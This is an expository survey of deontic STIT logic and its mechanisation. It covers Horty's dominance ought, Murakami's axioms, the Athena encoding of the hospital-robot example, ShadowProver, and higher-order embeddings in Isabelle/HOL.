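# Automated reasoning about agents' obligations: proof assistants, model checking, and proof search with counter-models

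## Agents, choices and obligations in formal logic

Deontic logic is the branch of formal logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Georg Henrik von Wright gave it its modern symbolic form in 1951, and people have since used it in contract law, software contracts and the design of autonomous machines. In automated reasoning, a person writes in symbols what some agents can do and what they ought to do, and a program works out whether a further duty follows, whether a planned action would breach a duty, or whether an agent can still comply with all its duties.

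Much of this work rests on STIT logic, the logic of "seeing to it that", which Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed to analyse choices that several agents make at once. John Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) added an account of what each agent ought to do.

### Why necessity cannot stand in for duty

It would be convenient to state duties in the well-tested logics of necessity and possibility that engineers already use to verify hardware and software, but these logics cannot consistently describe a breach of duty, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) explain in *Algorithmic Ethics*. In these logics, □p means that p holds in every accessible world, for instance at every future moment, and p follows from □p because what is necessary is true. If □ is read as "it is obligatory that", then every duty is fulfilled, so a car that ought to change lanes does change lanes. A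 breach of duty would be □p ∧ ¬p, which is a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the logic is no help in determining what a driver should do after breaking a rule.

Unlike a necessary truth, a norm can be violated and still hold. Shea-Blymyer (2021) points out in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* that a self-driving car that tries to stop at every stop sign will still run one when its brakes fail. Necessity also blurs distinctions that matter when several agents act. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compare four sentences: the car *will* change lanes, it *can* change lanes, it *sees to it that* it changes lanes, and it *ought to* change lanes. A car that slides into another lane on a slippery patch makes the "will" sentence true but not the "sees to it that" sentence. A car that can change lanes may stay where it is, and one that ought to may be unable to. They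 want a logic with an operator for each of these notions, so that new cases don't require new atomic sentences.

Standard deontic logic, which grew out of von Wright's system, gives up the step from □p to p. It singles out some worlds as ideal and counts p as obligatory when p holds in all of them. The actual world need not be ideal, so p can be obligatory but false. The system does not represent agents. Horty gave a counterexample to the obvious repair, which is to read "Ann ought to do it" as "it ought to be the case that Ann does it". Paul McNamara retells it in his review *Agency and Deontic Logic, by John F. Horty*. You can gamble $5 or keep it. If you gamble, you end up with $10 if you win and nothing if you lose. You win in all the best worlds, and winning requires gambling, so you gamble in all of them. The repair therefore implies that you ought to gamble, although you don't control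 whether you win. Horty thought this decisive. McNamara is less sure, because the argument relies on the contested principle that whatever a desirable outcome requires ought itself to be the case.

### Choice cells and seeing to it

STIT logic models time as a tree. At each moment, several histories (complete courses of events) are still open, and an agent acts by ruling some of them out. Because the basic language cannot refer to earlier or later moments, *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) reduces the tree to a single moment. This version is enough for nearly everything in this section.

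A model then starts from a non-empty set W of worlds. Each world is one way the present moment could turn out once everybody has chosen. For every agent i, the model divides W into choice cells, which do not overlap and together cover W. To choose is to select a cell. Which world inside the cell comes about depends on what the others do (or on chance, if the cells of all the agents together still leave more than one world open). Three operators describe this:

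- □φ, "φ is settled", is true when φ holds at every world in W.
- ◇φ, "φ is possible", is true when φ holds at one world in W at least.
- [i]φ, "agent i sees to it that φ", is true at a world w when φ holds at every world of the choice cell of i that contains w.

From here on, □ means settledness, not obligation. Every agent trivially sees to whatever is settled, so □φ implies [i]φ, and [i]φ in turn implies φ. The combination ◇[i]φ expresses ability, meaning that i has an available choice that would guarantee φ.

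The independence of agents condition requires that any combination of the agents' available choices can occur together. Any selection of one cell per agent must have a world in common, so no agent can remove another's option by choosing at the same moment.

Lyon and van Berkel's example of two cyclists makes a good small model. Jade and Kai ride towards each other on a two-lane road, and each can keep to their own left or right. There are four worlds: in w1 both keep left, in w2 Jade keeps right and Kai left, in w3 Jade keeps left and Kai right, and in w4 both keep right. They collide in w2 and w3. Jade's choice cells are {w1, w3} for left and {w2, w4} for right. Kai's are {w1, w2} for left and {w3, w4} for right. Each of Jade's cells shares exactly one world with each of Kai's, so independence holds.

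At w1, both cyclists ride left and pass safely. The formula [j]jade-left is true there, because Jade rides left throughout her cell {w1, w3}. But [j]¬collision is false at w1, because they crash in w3, which is in the same cell. The formula ◇[j]¬collision is also false, because Jade's other cell contains w2, where they also crash. A safe passage is possible, but neither cyclist can guarantee it alone.

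McNamara objects that "seeing to it" is too demanding as an account of agency. Suppose somebody fires a gun at you and the bullet hits, though a random gust could have blown it off course. No choice of the shooter's guaranteed the hit, so on this analysis the shooter did not see to it that you were hit, which in McNamara's words "smacks of getting away with murder". The strict reading is often the right one for a designer who wants a machine to *ensure* something, but it is plainly incomplete for assigning blame afterwards.

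### Duty from dominance

Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, determines which choices an agent ought to make using an idea from the theory of decisions under uncertainty, where probabilities are not available. Each world has a numerical value that is the same for all agents, unlike payoffs in game theory. These values rank agent i's choices as follows.

1. For two sets of worlds X and Y, X ≤ Y when every world in X has a value no higher than any world in Y.
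2. A *state* for i is what remains open once every other agent has picked a cell. For Jade there are two states, Kai riding left and Kai riding right.
3. Choice K′ weakly dominates choice K when, in every state S, K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S. It strictly dominates K when, in addition, K does not weakly dominate K′.
4. A choice is optimal when no other choice of i strictly dominates it.
5. ⊗_i φ, "agent i ought to see to it that φ", is true when φ holds throughout every optimal choice of i.

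The second step uses what decision theorists call sure-thing reasoning, which says that an agent should prefer one option to another if it does at least as well whatever the rest of the world does. Suppose that if Jade rides left, the outcome is worth 10 when Kai rides left and 2 when Kai rides right, and that if Jade rides right, it is worth 9 and 1 respectively. The first step compares whole cells, and because the values in {10, 2} and {9, 1} overlap, it ranks neither cell as at least as good as the other. Comparing the options state by state shows that riding left is better for Jade whichever way Kai rides.

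Independence also matters here, because without it some K ∩ S could be empty, and every comparison with an empty set holds trivially. *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (Murakami 2007) gives an example about a logic job in Britain and a job outside logic in Japan. Neither option dominates at first. Britain dominates once the job outside logic is removed, but only in a model with empty cells, which violates independence.

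Here are two ways to value the four worlds in the road example. The "keep-left" values assign 1 to the world where both riders keep left and 0 to the other three. The "same-side" values assign 1 to the two safe worlds and 0 to the two with collisions.

| Jade's choice | Kai left, keep-left values | Kai right, keep-left values | Kai left, same-side values | Kai right, same-side values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
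| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the keep-left values, Jade does better on the left if Kai rides left (1 against 0) and no worse if Kai rides right (0 against 0). Left strictly dominates right, so {w1, w3} is Jade's only optimal choice and ⊗_j jade-left is true. Kai ought to ride left by the same argument. Jade's duty holds at all four worlds, including w2, where Jade rides on the right, so ⊗_j jade-left and [j]¬jade-left are both true at w2. Jade sees to it that the duty goes unmet, and no contradiction follows.

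Jade has no duty to avoid a collision, though, because the optimal cell contains w3, in which Kai is on the wrong side. If both cyclists do what they ought, they jointly ensure that they pass safely.

With the same-side values left is better for Jade if Kai goes left, and right is better if Kai goes right. Neither choice dominates, both are optimal, and between them they cover all of W. So ⊗_j φ is true only when φ holds everywhere, which is to say that nothing is obligatory for Jade except what is settled anyway. The duty to ride left has gone, and no duty to match Kai's side has taken its place. (Horty's gambler ends up in the same position: neither staking the $5 nor keeping it dominates, so there is no duty to do either.)

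Rong and Ding (2025) deliberately accept a similar limit in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*. A single impersonal "ought" could require the agents to coordinate, for instance by playing an equilibrium of a coordination game, but they argue that legal duties fall on each agent separately, often irrespective of what the others do at the time. McNamara's complaint goes further and seems to me more serious in practice. Suppose you have promised to be somewhere and can only get there by car. At every crossing, another driver could run the light and kill you. If that happened, staying at home would have been better, so driving does not dominate staying at home, and on the dominance account you have no duty to keep the appointment. Since other people can nearly always spoil what we do, dominance will produce far fewer duties than people believe they have.

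When an agent has infinitely many choices, there may be no optimal one, and step 5 would then make everything obligatory, including contradictions. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) avoids this with a more general clause adapted from Horty. The clause makes ⊗_i φ true when, for every choice K that fails to guarantee φ, there is a choice K′ that strictly dominates K and guarantees φ, and every choice that weakly dominates K′ also guarantees φ. Murakami illustrates this with an agent who picks a natural number n and gets a world of value n. No pick is best, but the agent ought to pick a number above 2, because 3 is better than any number that isn't above 2, and every number better than 3 is also above 2. The agent need not pick an even number, because for every even number there is a larger, and so better, odd one.

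### Ideal worlds in place of utilities

Numbers are awkward for a prover, and often nobody knows where they should come from. The relational version of the logic drops them. In Lyon and van Berkel's 2024 models each agent i simply has a set I_i of ideal worlds, on which they place three conditions:

- I_i is a subset of W, so that what is ideal can happen at this moment.
- I_i is not empty.
- If a world is in I_i, so is every other world in the same choice cell of i.

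The last condition ties the ideal to what i can choose by requiring the worlds in each cell to be either all ideal or all non-ideal. The formula ⊗_i φ is true when φ holds at every world in I_i. An optional condition caps the number of choices per agent at some k.

Rong and Ding impose matching conditions in their logic, which they explain to mean that at least one of the actions available to an agent at a moment is allowed, and that the agent ought to take an allowed action. They also defend keeping I_i the same in every world within a moment. They argue that nothing distinguishes one open world from another until the agents have chosen, so it would be unreasonable to give an agent different duties in them. Duties can still change from one moment to the next. In their example, when a buyer accepts an offer for a phone, the buyer acquires a duty to pay and the seller a duty to hand it over,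 both starting at the next moment.

In the cyclist example, Lyon and van Berkel assume that British traffic law requires everyone to ride on the left. They set I_j = {w1, w3} and I_k = {w1, w2}. Jade's duty follows directly from I_j, without any judgment of how bad a collision is.

Either kind of model can safely replace the other because exactly the same formulas are valid in both. Van Berkel and Lyon proved this in 2019 for a richer language that also has operators for past and future. The argument has two directions, and for models with a single moment both are short enough to follow by hand.

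Start with utilities, and suppose each agent has finitely many choices. Let I_i be the union of i's optimal cells. It is not empty, since with finitely many choices something is always undominated, and it consists of whole cells. Every ⊗_i φ keeps its truth value, because "φ holds throughout every optimal choice" and "φ holds throughout their union" amount to the same thing. (For the general case van Berkel and Lyon go through the axioms instead.)

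Starting instead from ideal worlds, we can give a world the value 1 if it is ideal for every agent and 0 otherwise. If K is an ideal cell of agent i and K′ is a non-ideal one, every world in K′ has value 0, so K does at least as well in every state. By independence, there is a state in which all the other agents make ideal choices, and there K has value 1, so K strictly dominates K′. Any two ideal cells have the same value in every state, 1 if all the other agents make ideal choices and 0 otherwise. The optimal choices are therefore exactly the ideal ones, and again no duty changes.

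For the cyclists, w1 is the only world that is ideal for both, so it gets 1 and the rest get 0, which are the keep-left values. Both riding right is perfectly safe but scores the same as a crash, so numbers constructed this way mean little. The theorem preserves validity, but not everything a modeller might want from a finer scale, such as the ranking of second-best outcomes that conditional obligations need.

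Two-valued scales cause a further problem when the logic includes time. If each whole history has a fixed value, the agents can reach a moment at which every history still open has the same value. Van Berkel and Lyon observe that from then on, only what is settled is obligatory, and nobody can violate a duty again. They therefore attach values to worlds at a moment.

### Murakami's axioms

In 2004 Yuko Murakami gave a complete list of axioms for Horty's dominance ought, which means that every valid formula is derivable from them and nothing else is. Both □ and [i] obey the usual laws for dividing worlds into cells (logicians call these laws S5). In the form that van Berkel and Lyon use, the remaining principles are these:

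| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| □φ → ([i]φ ∧ ⊗_i φ) | Each agent sees to, and ought to see to, whatever is settled |
| (◇[1]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇[n]φₙ) → ◇([1]φ₁ ∧ … ∧ [n]φₙ) | What the agents can secure separately, they can secure together |
| ⊗_i(φ → ψ) → (⊗_i φ → ⊗_i ψ) | Duties combine by ordinary inference |
| ⊗_i φ → ◇[i]φ | Ought implies can |
| ◇⊗_i φ → □⊗_i φ | Duties are the same throughout the moment |
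| □([i]φ → [i]ψ) → (⊗_i φ → ⊗_i ψ) | If securing φ always secures ψ, a duty to secure φ brings a duty to secure ψ |

The rules of inference are modus ponens and the rule that any theorem is settled. Murakami also proved that the logic is decidable and, in doing so, that every consistent formula has a finite model using only the values 0 and 1. The construction depends on the independence of agents, as did the argument with ideal worlds. The same axioms work if each agent has its own scale of values.

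Ought-implies-can is easy to check in the relational models. Each ideal world of i lies in a cell whose worlds are all ideal. If ⊗_i φ is true, φ therefore holds throughout that cell, and i can guarantee φ by choosing it. Philosophers have meant several things by ought-implies-can, and van Berkel and Lyon (2021) formalise ten of them in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*. The version checked here requires only ability, so it allows duties that nobody could fail to fulfil, such as Jade's "duty" to ride either left or not left. Those who object to such duties can use ⊗_i φ ∧ ¬□φ, which adds that φ might have turned out false.

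Other consequences are harder to dismiss. An agent can never have both a duty to φ and a duty to ¬φ, because some ideal world would have to satisfy both φ and ¬φ, so the logic rules out genuine moral dilemmas. A duty to φ also implies a duty to φ-or-ψ for any ψ. This is Ross's paradox, which Murakami illustrates with a letter that you ought to post, and therefore ought to post or burn. Likewise, Jade ought to see to it that she rides left or collides with Kai.

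### Three questions to put to a machine

With the logic in place, a program can take on three quite different jobs.

A proof checker tests each step of a proof against the rules of the logic. For example, someone might claim that if Jade ought to see to φ and Kai ought to see to ψ, they can do both at once. The proof has two steps. Ought-implies-can gives ◇[j]φ and ◇[k]ψ, and the independence axiom then gives ◇([j]φ ∧ [k]ψ). The checker accepts this proof. It would reject the proof if the second step were missing, but that would not settle whether the claim itself holds. Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello did this kind of checking in 2005, when they encoded Horty's logic in a system called Athena.

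Model checking determines whether a formula is true in a given model, which is a full description of one situation. For ⊗_j jade-left and the cyclists with keep-left values, the program computes Jade's optimal choices, checks whether she rides left in all of them, and returns yes. With the same-side values, it returns no. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas apply model checking to a model of a self-driving car's controller. The result is only as reliable as the model and does not carry over to other models.

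*Is this formula valid?* The input contains no model here, and the formula must be true at every world of every model. We can also ask whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules and facts by testing the validity of one long conditional, with the rules and facts as its "if" part. The program must find a proof on its own to answer yes, but a single counter-model is enough to answer no. For example, the cyclists with same-side values are a counter-model to ⊗_j jade-left. Lyon and van Berkel's procedure is designed to return either a proof or a counter-model for any formula of the logic.

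## Natural-deduction proofs of obligations in the Athena system

Of these three methods, proof checking requires the most from its user, because a person or another program must first find the proof. It helps if the proof looks like one a person would write. Gerhard Gentzen designed natural deduction, which he published in 1935, for writing such proofs. You suppose something, work out what follows, then discharge the supposition by making it the "if" part of a conditional.

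Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, give as an example a theorem that the Logic Theorist, an early AI program, proved in 1956:

1. Assume p → q.
2. Assume ¬q.
3. Suppose p, hoping for a contradiction.
4. Lines 1 and 3 give q.
5. Line 4 contradicts line 2, so the supposition in line 3 was false: ¬p.
6. Discharging line 2 gives ¬q → ¬p.
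7. Discharging line 1 gives (p → q) → (¬q → ¬p).

The researchers prefer natural deduction because people have to oversee what a robot concludes. Many automatic provers instead use resolution, which breaks formulas into small clauses and searches for a contradiction among them, producing proofs that hardly anyone outside the field can read.

Natural deduction works just as well for duties. With two of Murakami's axioms, we can show that whoever has a duty also has a duty to have it:

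1. Assume ⊗_i φ.
2. Whatever is true is possible, so ◇⊗_i φ.
3. Duties are the same throughout the moment, so □⊗_i φ.
4. Each agent ought to see to whatever is settled, so ⊗_i ⊗_i φ.
5. Discharging line 1 gives ⊗_i φ → ⊗_i ⊗_i φ.

This odd little theorem turns out to matter for the hospital robots below.

### Formulas as data, rules as methods

Athena is an interactive theorem prover by Konstantine Arkoudas. Its logic is first-order, with typed objects, functions, relations and quantifiers, but it lacks the operators □ and ⊗. In 2005, Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello therefore represented Horty's logic in Athena and used Athena to prove theorems about it.

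This requires representing formulas as data. Bringsjord and colleagues recommend a simple version of the encoding to readers who want to check the work themselves. In it, ⊗_R1 ¬term becomes o(r1, n(term)), where o builds an ought-formula from an agent and a formula, and n builds a negation. A relation T marks the encoded formulas that are theorems. Since formulas are now objects, Athena's quantifiers can range over them, so a single statement of ought-implies-can covers every agent and every formula.

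Athena implements the rules of inference as methods, which are procedures that end in either a theorem or an error. While a proof runs, Athena maintains an assumption base of everything established or assumed so far. The method for modus ponens checks the assumption base for φ → ψ and φ. If it finds both, it adds ψ; otherwise, it stops with an error. Users can combine the basic methods into long programs with their own loops and searches. Such a program may fail or run forever, but any formula it yields could also be derived step by step with the basic methods.

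Athena can also call outside provers such as Vampire, Spass and E, and each call is a method like any other. This spares the user tedious steps, but anyone who accepts a step proved this way is trusting the outside prover as well as Athena's small set of rules.

The group had encoded a logic of knowledge in Athena before it encoded Horty's logic. *Metareasoning for Multi-agent Epistemic Logics* describes this earlier encoding and a tactic (a reusable proof-finding program) that solves the general form of the wise men puzzle, in which people work out the colour of their own hats from what the others know. According to Bringsjord and colleagues, implementations of similar logics can share much of their code.

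### Two robots on a night shift

The 2006 paper sets its example in an intensive care unit in the then distant year 2020. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, and robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a very costly drug. R1 could perform the action *term*, which ends the first patient's life support so that five other people can have the organs. R2 could perform *delay*, which holds back the drug to save the hospital money. Four ethical codes are candidates for governing the robots:

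| Code | Duties it imposes |
|---|---|
| J | ⊗_R1 term |
| J* | the duty in J, and ⊗_R2 delay |
| O | ⊗_R2 ¬delay |
| O* | the duty in O, and ⊗_R1 ¬term |

(The English gloss on J* has R1 delaying the drug, evidently by mistake, since R2 has charge of that patient.) Further premises attach a grade to each combination of actions, from the best, +!!, to the worst, −!!:

| | R2 gives the drug | R2 delays it |
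|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps life support on | +!! | − |
| R1 ends life support | −! | −!! |

The last premise concerns what Bringsjord and colleagues call stringent obligations. If a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to φ, then it does see to φ (⊗_i ⊗_i φ → [i]φ).

The user now supposes each code in turn and searches for a proof of +!!. The search succeeds for O* and fails for the other three. The successful proof can be done by hand. If O* holds, R1 ought to keep life support on and, because O* includes O, R2 ought not to delay the drug. By the theorem derived above, both duties are stringent, so both robots do what they ought, and the table gives +!!. Bringsjord and colleagues call the proofs easy but report no run times. They say they implemented and demonstrated the example the year before.

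A counter-model shows why the search fails for O. It has four worlds, one for each combination of the two robots' choices. Every world is ideal for R1, and the worlds ideal for R2 are those in which R2 gives the drug. In the world where R1 ends life support and R2 gives the drug, O is the only code in force. Every premise is true there, R2 does its duty, and R1 has no duty it could break, yet the outcome is −!.

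Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that the best result can be obtained only under O*. That is too strong, because R1 may also leave the machine running under O. Unlike O, O* guarantees the best result.

Much of the guarantee comes from the stringency premise. Bringsjord and colleagues present a stringent duty as more demanding than an ordinary one, but the two are the same in Murakami's logic, where an agent with a duty also has a duty to have it. The premise therefore amounts to ⊗_i φ → [i]φ, which means that these robots never breach a duty. Bringsjord and colleagues leave it to human oversight to establish that the premise is provable, remarking that it has the same form as a well-known modal theorem. But the premise is not provable in Horty's logic. The cyclists of the previous section are a counter-model, since Jade breaches the duty to ride left in w2.

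Adding the premise ⊗_i φ → [i]φ as an axiom would also be unsafe. Theorems are settled, so □(⊗_i φ → [i]φ) would hold. Since duties are settled too, ⊗_i φ would imply □[i]φ, and therefore □φ. Agents would then have duties to do only what nobody could avoid. The premise has to remain a contingent claim about two well-behaved robots, and the encoding has to keep such claims separate from theorems. One way to do this is to use sequents, which are proof lines that list their premises, as the earlier Athena encoding of the logic of knowledge did.

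An independent group later redid the example without STIT logic. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) formalises the four codes in standard deontic logic and uses satisfiability tests, which check whether a set of formulas can all be true together. A code does not guarantee the best outcome if it is compatible with that outcome failing to occur. The tests showed that J, J* and O are insufficient, in agreement with the 2006 answers. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) explains that standard deontic logic translates into a description logic (a family of languages for structured knowledge) for which the prover Hyper has a decision procedure, so Hyper can always answer these questions. A logic without agents can thus reproduce the earlier answers, which suggests that the hospital example depends little on agency. None of its four queries depends on what one robot could achieve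 without the other's cooperation.

### Acting only on proof

The example illustrates a larger proposal that robots should perform only actions that can be proved permissible in a deontic logic chosen by people. In a talk the same year, *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) divided the work into four steps. Human overseers choose an ethical theory and its rules, someone formalises them in a deontic logic, programmers mechanise the logic, and every action then needs a proof of permissibility that can be put into plain English.

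The prover also needs general axioms, for example about the order of time, and local facts such as the hospital's floor plan. Bringsjord and colleagues expected no more than about four million formulas in all and thought that existing provers could reason over that many fast enough. Their main argument is that proof justifies more trust in a robot than testing does, because a robot can pass any number of tests and still fail the next one, while a proof holds whenever its premises are true.

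That advantage is conditional, because a checked proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises by the encoded rules. It does not guarantee that those rules are Horty's, that the code captures what the overseers meant, that *term* correctly describes what the robot's arm is doing, or even that the premises are consistent. If the overseers carelessly adopted J together with O*, it would follow that R1 ought to end life support and ought not to end it, which is impossible in this logic. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Athena would accept a proof of +!! and also a proof of −!!. Ruling this out requires a model in which all the premises are true, which a proof checker does not supply.

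When the prover reaches no verdict, Bringsjord and colleagues would suspend the robot's behaviour while a human team investigates. This is the right default for R1, because life support stays on, but if R2 waits for a proof that it may give the drug, it delays the drug. Waiting for proof can also breach the proposal's second condition, that robots perform all relevant obligatory actions (subject to ties and conflicts). Bringsjord and colleagues concede that their two conditions do not cover situations in which somebody has already done wrong.

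### The three gaps that Lyon and van Berkel name

Lyon and van Berkel call the Athena encoding an important first step but say it did not address three essential things: correct termination, the constructive generation of explicit proofs, and explainability when proof search fails.

They are right about termination, and the 2006 paper does not claim it. But the same paper mentions that Murakami had shown the logic to be decidable, so a procedure that always answers was possible in principle. Translating the question into first-order logic for a prover like Vampire loses that guarantee, because no procedure recognises every non-theorem of first-order logic. Bringsjord's talk gives other reasons for keeping people involved. One slide calls machines "such dim reasoners", and another, headed "Beyond Reach of Turing Machines", lists ethical reasoning. Murakami's result means that a Turing machine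 can decide questions of validity about the dominance ought, though it does not settle the matter for ethics in general.

Athena proofs are fully explicit, and the 2005 work included a mechanised example, so the complaint about explicit proofs needs qualification. The work lacked a procedure that reliably generates such proofs for Horty's logic, so the user writes them with help from tactics and outside provers. The wise men tactic shows that Athena could generate proofs for a particular family of problems, but it is far from a general method.

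The group had more tools for dealing with failed searches than the complaint suggests. The 2006 paper states that finding a counter-model shows a formula to be unprovable, requires the interactive system to give access to model finders, and recommends one called Paradox. *Specification, Abduction, and Proof* describes model generation as already part of Athena. Even so, the three failed hospital queries are given with the answer "NO" and no counter-model. A model of the first-order encoding would have explained little anyway. It would show which encoded formulas carry the label T, but it need not contain any worlds or choice cells, so an overseer could not tell from it that R1 is free to pull the plug. The complaint is therefore largely right, and Lyon and van Berkel's own terminating search directly addresses it.

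### Beliefs, intentions and quantifiers

The group itself moved in another direction, towards richer languages. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that a robot may not harm a human being, is already beyond the logic of the hospital example. Bringsjord and colleagues sketch the part about causing injury as follows:

∀x∀y∀p((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊗_x ¬p))

The formula quantifies over robots, humans and states of affairs. Without quantifiers, one would need a separate formula for every robot, person and kind of injury.

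The deontic cognitive event calculus has such quantifiers. It combines a standard first-order theory of events and their effects with operators for what an agent perceives, knows, believes, desires and intends at a given time. Its conditional obligation operator, O(a, t, φ, ψ), means that at time t agent a ought to bring about ψ if φ holds. The calculus has no choice cells and does not derive duties by comparing choices, so it does not keep Horty's account of where duties come from.

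In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used the calculus to formalise an old principle about when an action with both good and bad effects is permissible. The action must not be forbidden, and its net benefit must exceed a threshold. The agent must intend some good effect and no bad one, and the harm must not be a means to the good. The formalisation omits a further condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation, because it requires difficult reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

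To decide whether a harm is a means to a benefit, the program deletes every background formula that mentions the things involved in the harm and checks whether the benefit is still provable. In two example cases, a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In the first, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill a third person. Without the formulas about that person, the program can still prove that the trolley leaves the main track and the two survive, so the death is a side effect. In the second, the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley. Without the formulas about that person, the program can't prove that the trolley stops, so the death is a means and the doctrine forbids the push. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect", since it gives unintuitive results when the harm and the benefit involve the same objects.

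The two cases used 39 and 38 formulas, and simulating the events took about 0.6 to 1.1 seconds per run. Checking the conditions on prohibition and intention took 0.57 seconds for both cases together, and the test for means took 0.49 seconds for the switch case and 0.055 seconds for the push case. The duty to save the two people was a premise, so the program did not have to derive it.

### A prover that may not stop

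Beliefs and knowledge create a problem for first-order provers, which replace equals by equals everywhere. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that Moe is the killer. If knowledge is an ordinary predicate, the prover substitutes "Moe" for "the owner of the knife" and derives that the detective knows that Moe is the killer, which is a contradiction derived from consistent facts.

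ShadowProver, the group's prover for the calculus, avoids this by hiding what an agent knows or believes from the first-order prover. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, describe the procedure for a small fragment of the calculus:

1. Replace every formula about a belief, obligation or goal by a fresh symbol with no internal structure (its "shadow").
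2. Give the shadowed premises and goal to an ordinary first-order prover. If it finds a proof, stop.
3. Otherwise return to the original premises, apply the rules for beliefs and obligations, and reason forward inside each agent's beliefs. Add the results to the premises.
4. If nothing new has appeared, report failure. If something has, go back to step 1.

For example, the premises may be that John believes "happy" and that John believes "smiling", and the goal that John believes "happy and smiling". In the first round, the prover treats these three statements as unrelated symbols and finds no proof. Reasoning inside John's beliefs then adds the belief "happy and smiling" to the premises, so the goal is among them in the second round.

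According to its specification, the algorithm returns a proof if one exists and "fail" otherwise. No program can always do this for a language that includes full first-order logic. The call in step 2 may never return, and the loop may keep finding new consequences forever. Govindarajulu and colleagues leave to future work the proofs that the algorithm is sound (it proves only what the inference rules allow) and complete (it proves everything they allow).

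The Athena encoding required its provers to solve an undecidable problem, even though Horty's propositional logic is decidable. The new calculus is itself undecidable, so no encoding can guarantee an answer. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge this but treat it as an efficiency problem that libraries of common proof patterns might ease. They also reject possible worlds and define each operator by its role in proofs. This makes new operators easy to add, but it provides no counter-models of the kind built above for code O.

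The loss matters because parts of the doctrine depend on something *not* being provable. An action passes the test on bad intentions if the program cannot prove that the agent intends any bad effect. When a search runs out of time, the user cannot tell whether no proof exists or the prover has not found one yet. Treating the time-out as "no bad intention" would pass the action even if a proof of bad intention exists.

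The same difficulty affects the group's most ambitious proposed use of its prover. In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) imagine guns fitted with an AI that locks them against unethical use. In their first simulation, ShadowProver took under a second on a laptop to prove that a would-be killer's gun must lock. In the second, it took three seconds to prove that a gun must *not* lock when someone uses it to stop the attacker and save four police officers. Without a proof of an exception, the gun stays locked, which is the cautious choice in the first case but would leave the officers undefended in the second.

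Real sensors would add the problem of inconsistent premises. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) addresses this problem with an "adjudicator" agent that must solve an ethical problem using other agents' reports, even when the reports conflict.

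## Embedding deontic logics in higher-order logic

The Athena work on Horty's logic lacked quantifiers inside the deontic language and counter-models that an overseer could read. Higher-order logic (HOL) can supply both. In Alonzo Church's 1940 formulation, HOL quantifies over sets and functions as well as individual objects. Mathematicians and engineers use it to verify theorems, software and hardware, so it has strong automatic provers. We can use these provers for a deontic logic once we rewrite its formulas as HOL statements about worlds.

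### Duties as functions on worlds

Every expression in HOL has a type. Suppose one type contains the worlds and another, bool, contains the two truth values. A formula such as jade-left is true at some worlds and false at others, so we can treat it as a function that takes a world and returns a truth value. We write such functions with λ, so "λw. …" is the function that takes a world w and returns the value of the expression after the dot. The negation of φ becomes λw. ¬(φ w), which is true at exactly the worlds where φ is false.

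Logicians call this a shallow semantical embedding, because it translates each formula directly into its meaning and keeps no record of its syntax. A deep embedding represents formulas as data, much as the Athena encoding did, and then defines when each one is true. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) point out in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* that deep embeddings typically require proofs by induction, which hinder automation.

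The relational models of deontic STIT logic translate into higher-order logic clause by clause. Each agent i gets a set I_i of ideal worlds and a relation R_i, where R_i w v means that w and v lie in the same choice cell of i.

| Formula | Translation into HOL |
|---|---|
| □φ | λw. ∀v. φ v |
| ◇φ | λw. ∃v. φ v |
| [i]φ | λw. ∀v. (R_i w v → φ v) |
| ⊗_i φ | λw. ∀v. (I_i v → φ v) |

In the last row, w does not appear after the dot, so an agent has the same duties at every world of the moment. The conditions on models become axioms:

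- R_i is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so it divides the worlds into cells.
- For two agents j and k, independence is ∀u. ∀v. ∃x. (R_j u x ∧ R_k v x).
- Some world is ideal: ∃v. I_i v.
- A cell with one ideal world is ideal throughout: ∀u. ∀v. ((I_i u ∧ R_i u v) → I_i v).

A formula φ is valid if ∀w. φ w follows from these axioms. For ought-implies-can, ⊗_i φ → ◇[i]φ, unfolding the definitions gives

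∀w. ((∀v. (I_i v → φ v)) → ∃u. ∀v. (R_i u v → φ v)).

The formula now contains no deontic symbols. Taking any ideal world as u proves it, by the same argument as in the relational models. Since φ stands for any function from worlds to truth values, this one proof covers every formula. Users can keep writing ⊗_i and □ while the software unfolds the definitions.

Quantifiers need only one more line, which translates "for all x, φ(x)" as λw. ∀x. (φ x w). If R and I take the agent as an additional argument, we can also quantify over agents. HOL also allows the quantifier over states of affairs in the sketch of Asimov's law, because a state of affairs is a function from worlds to truth values and HOL can quantify over functions.

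### Looking for a proof and a counter-model

Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant for this logic. Users can write a proof step by step or call Sledgehammer, a tool that passes the problem to several external provers. If one of them succeeds, Sledgehammer suggests a short command that Isabelle can use to rebuild the proof by its own rules. Isabelle users therefore don't have to trust the external prover, unlike Athena users who call one.

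Nitpick looks for counter-models by fixing a small number of worlds and searching for relations and truth values that make all the axioms true and the formula false. If it finds none, it can search again with more worlds.

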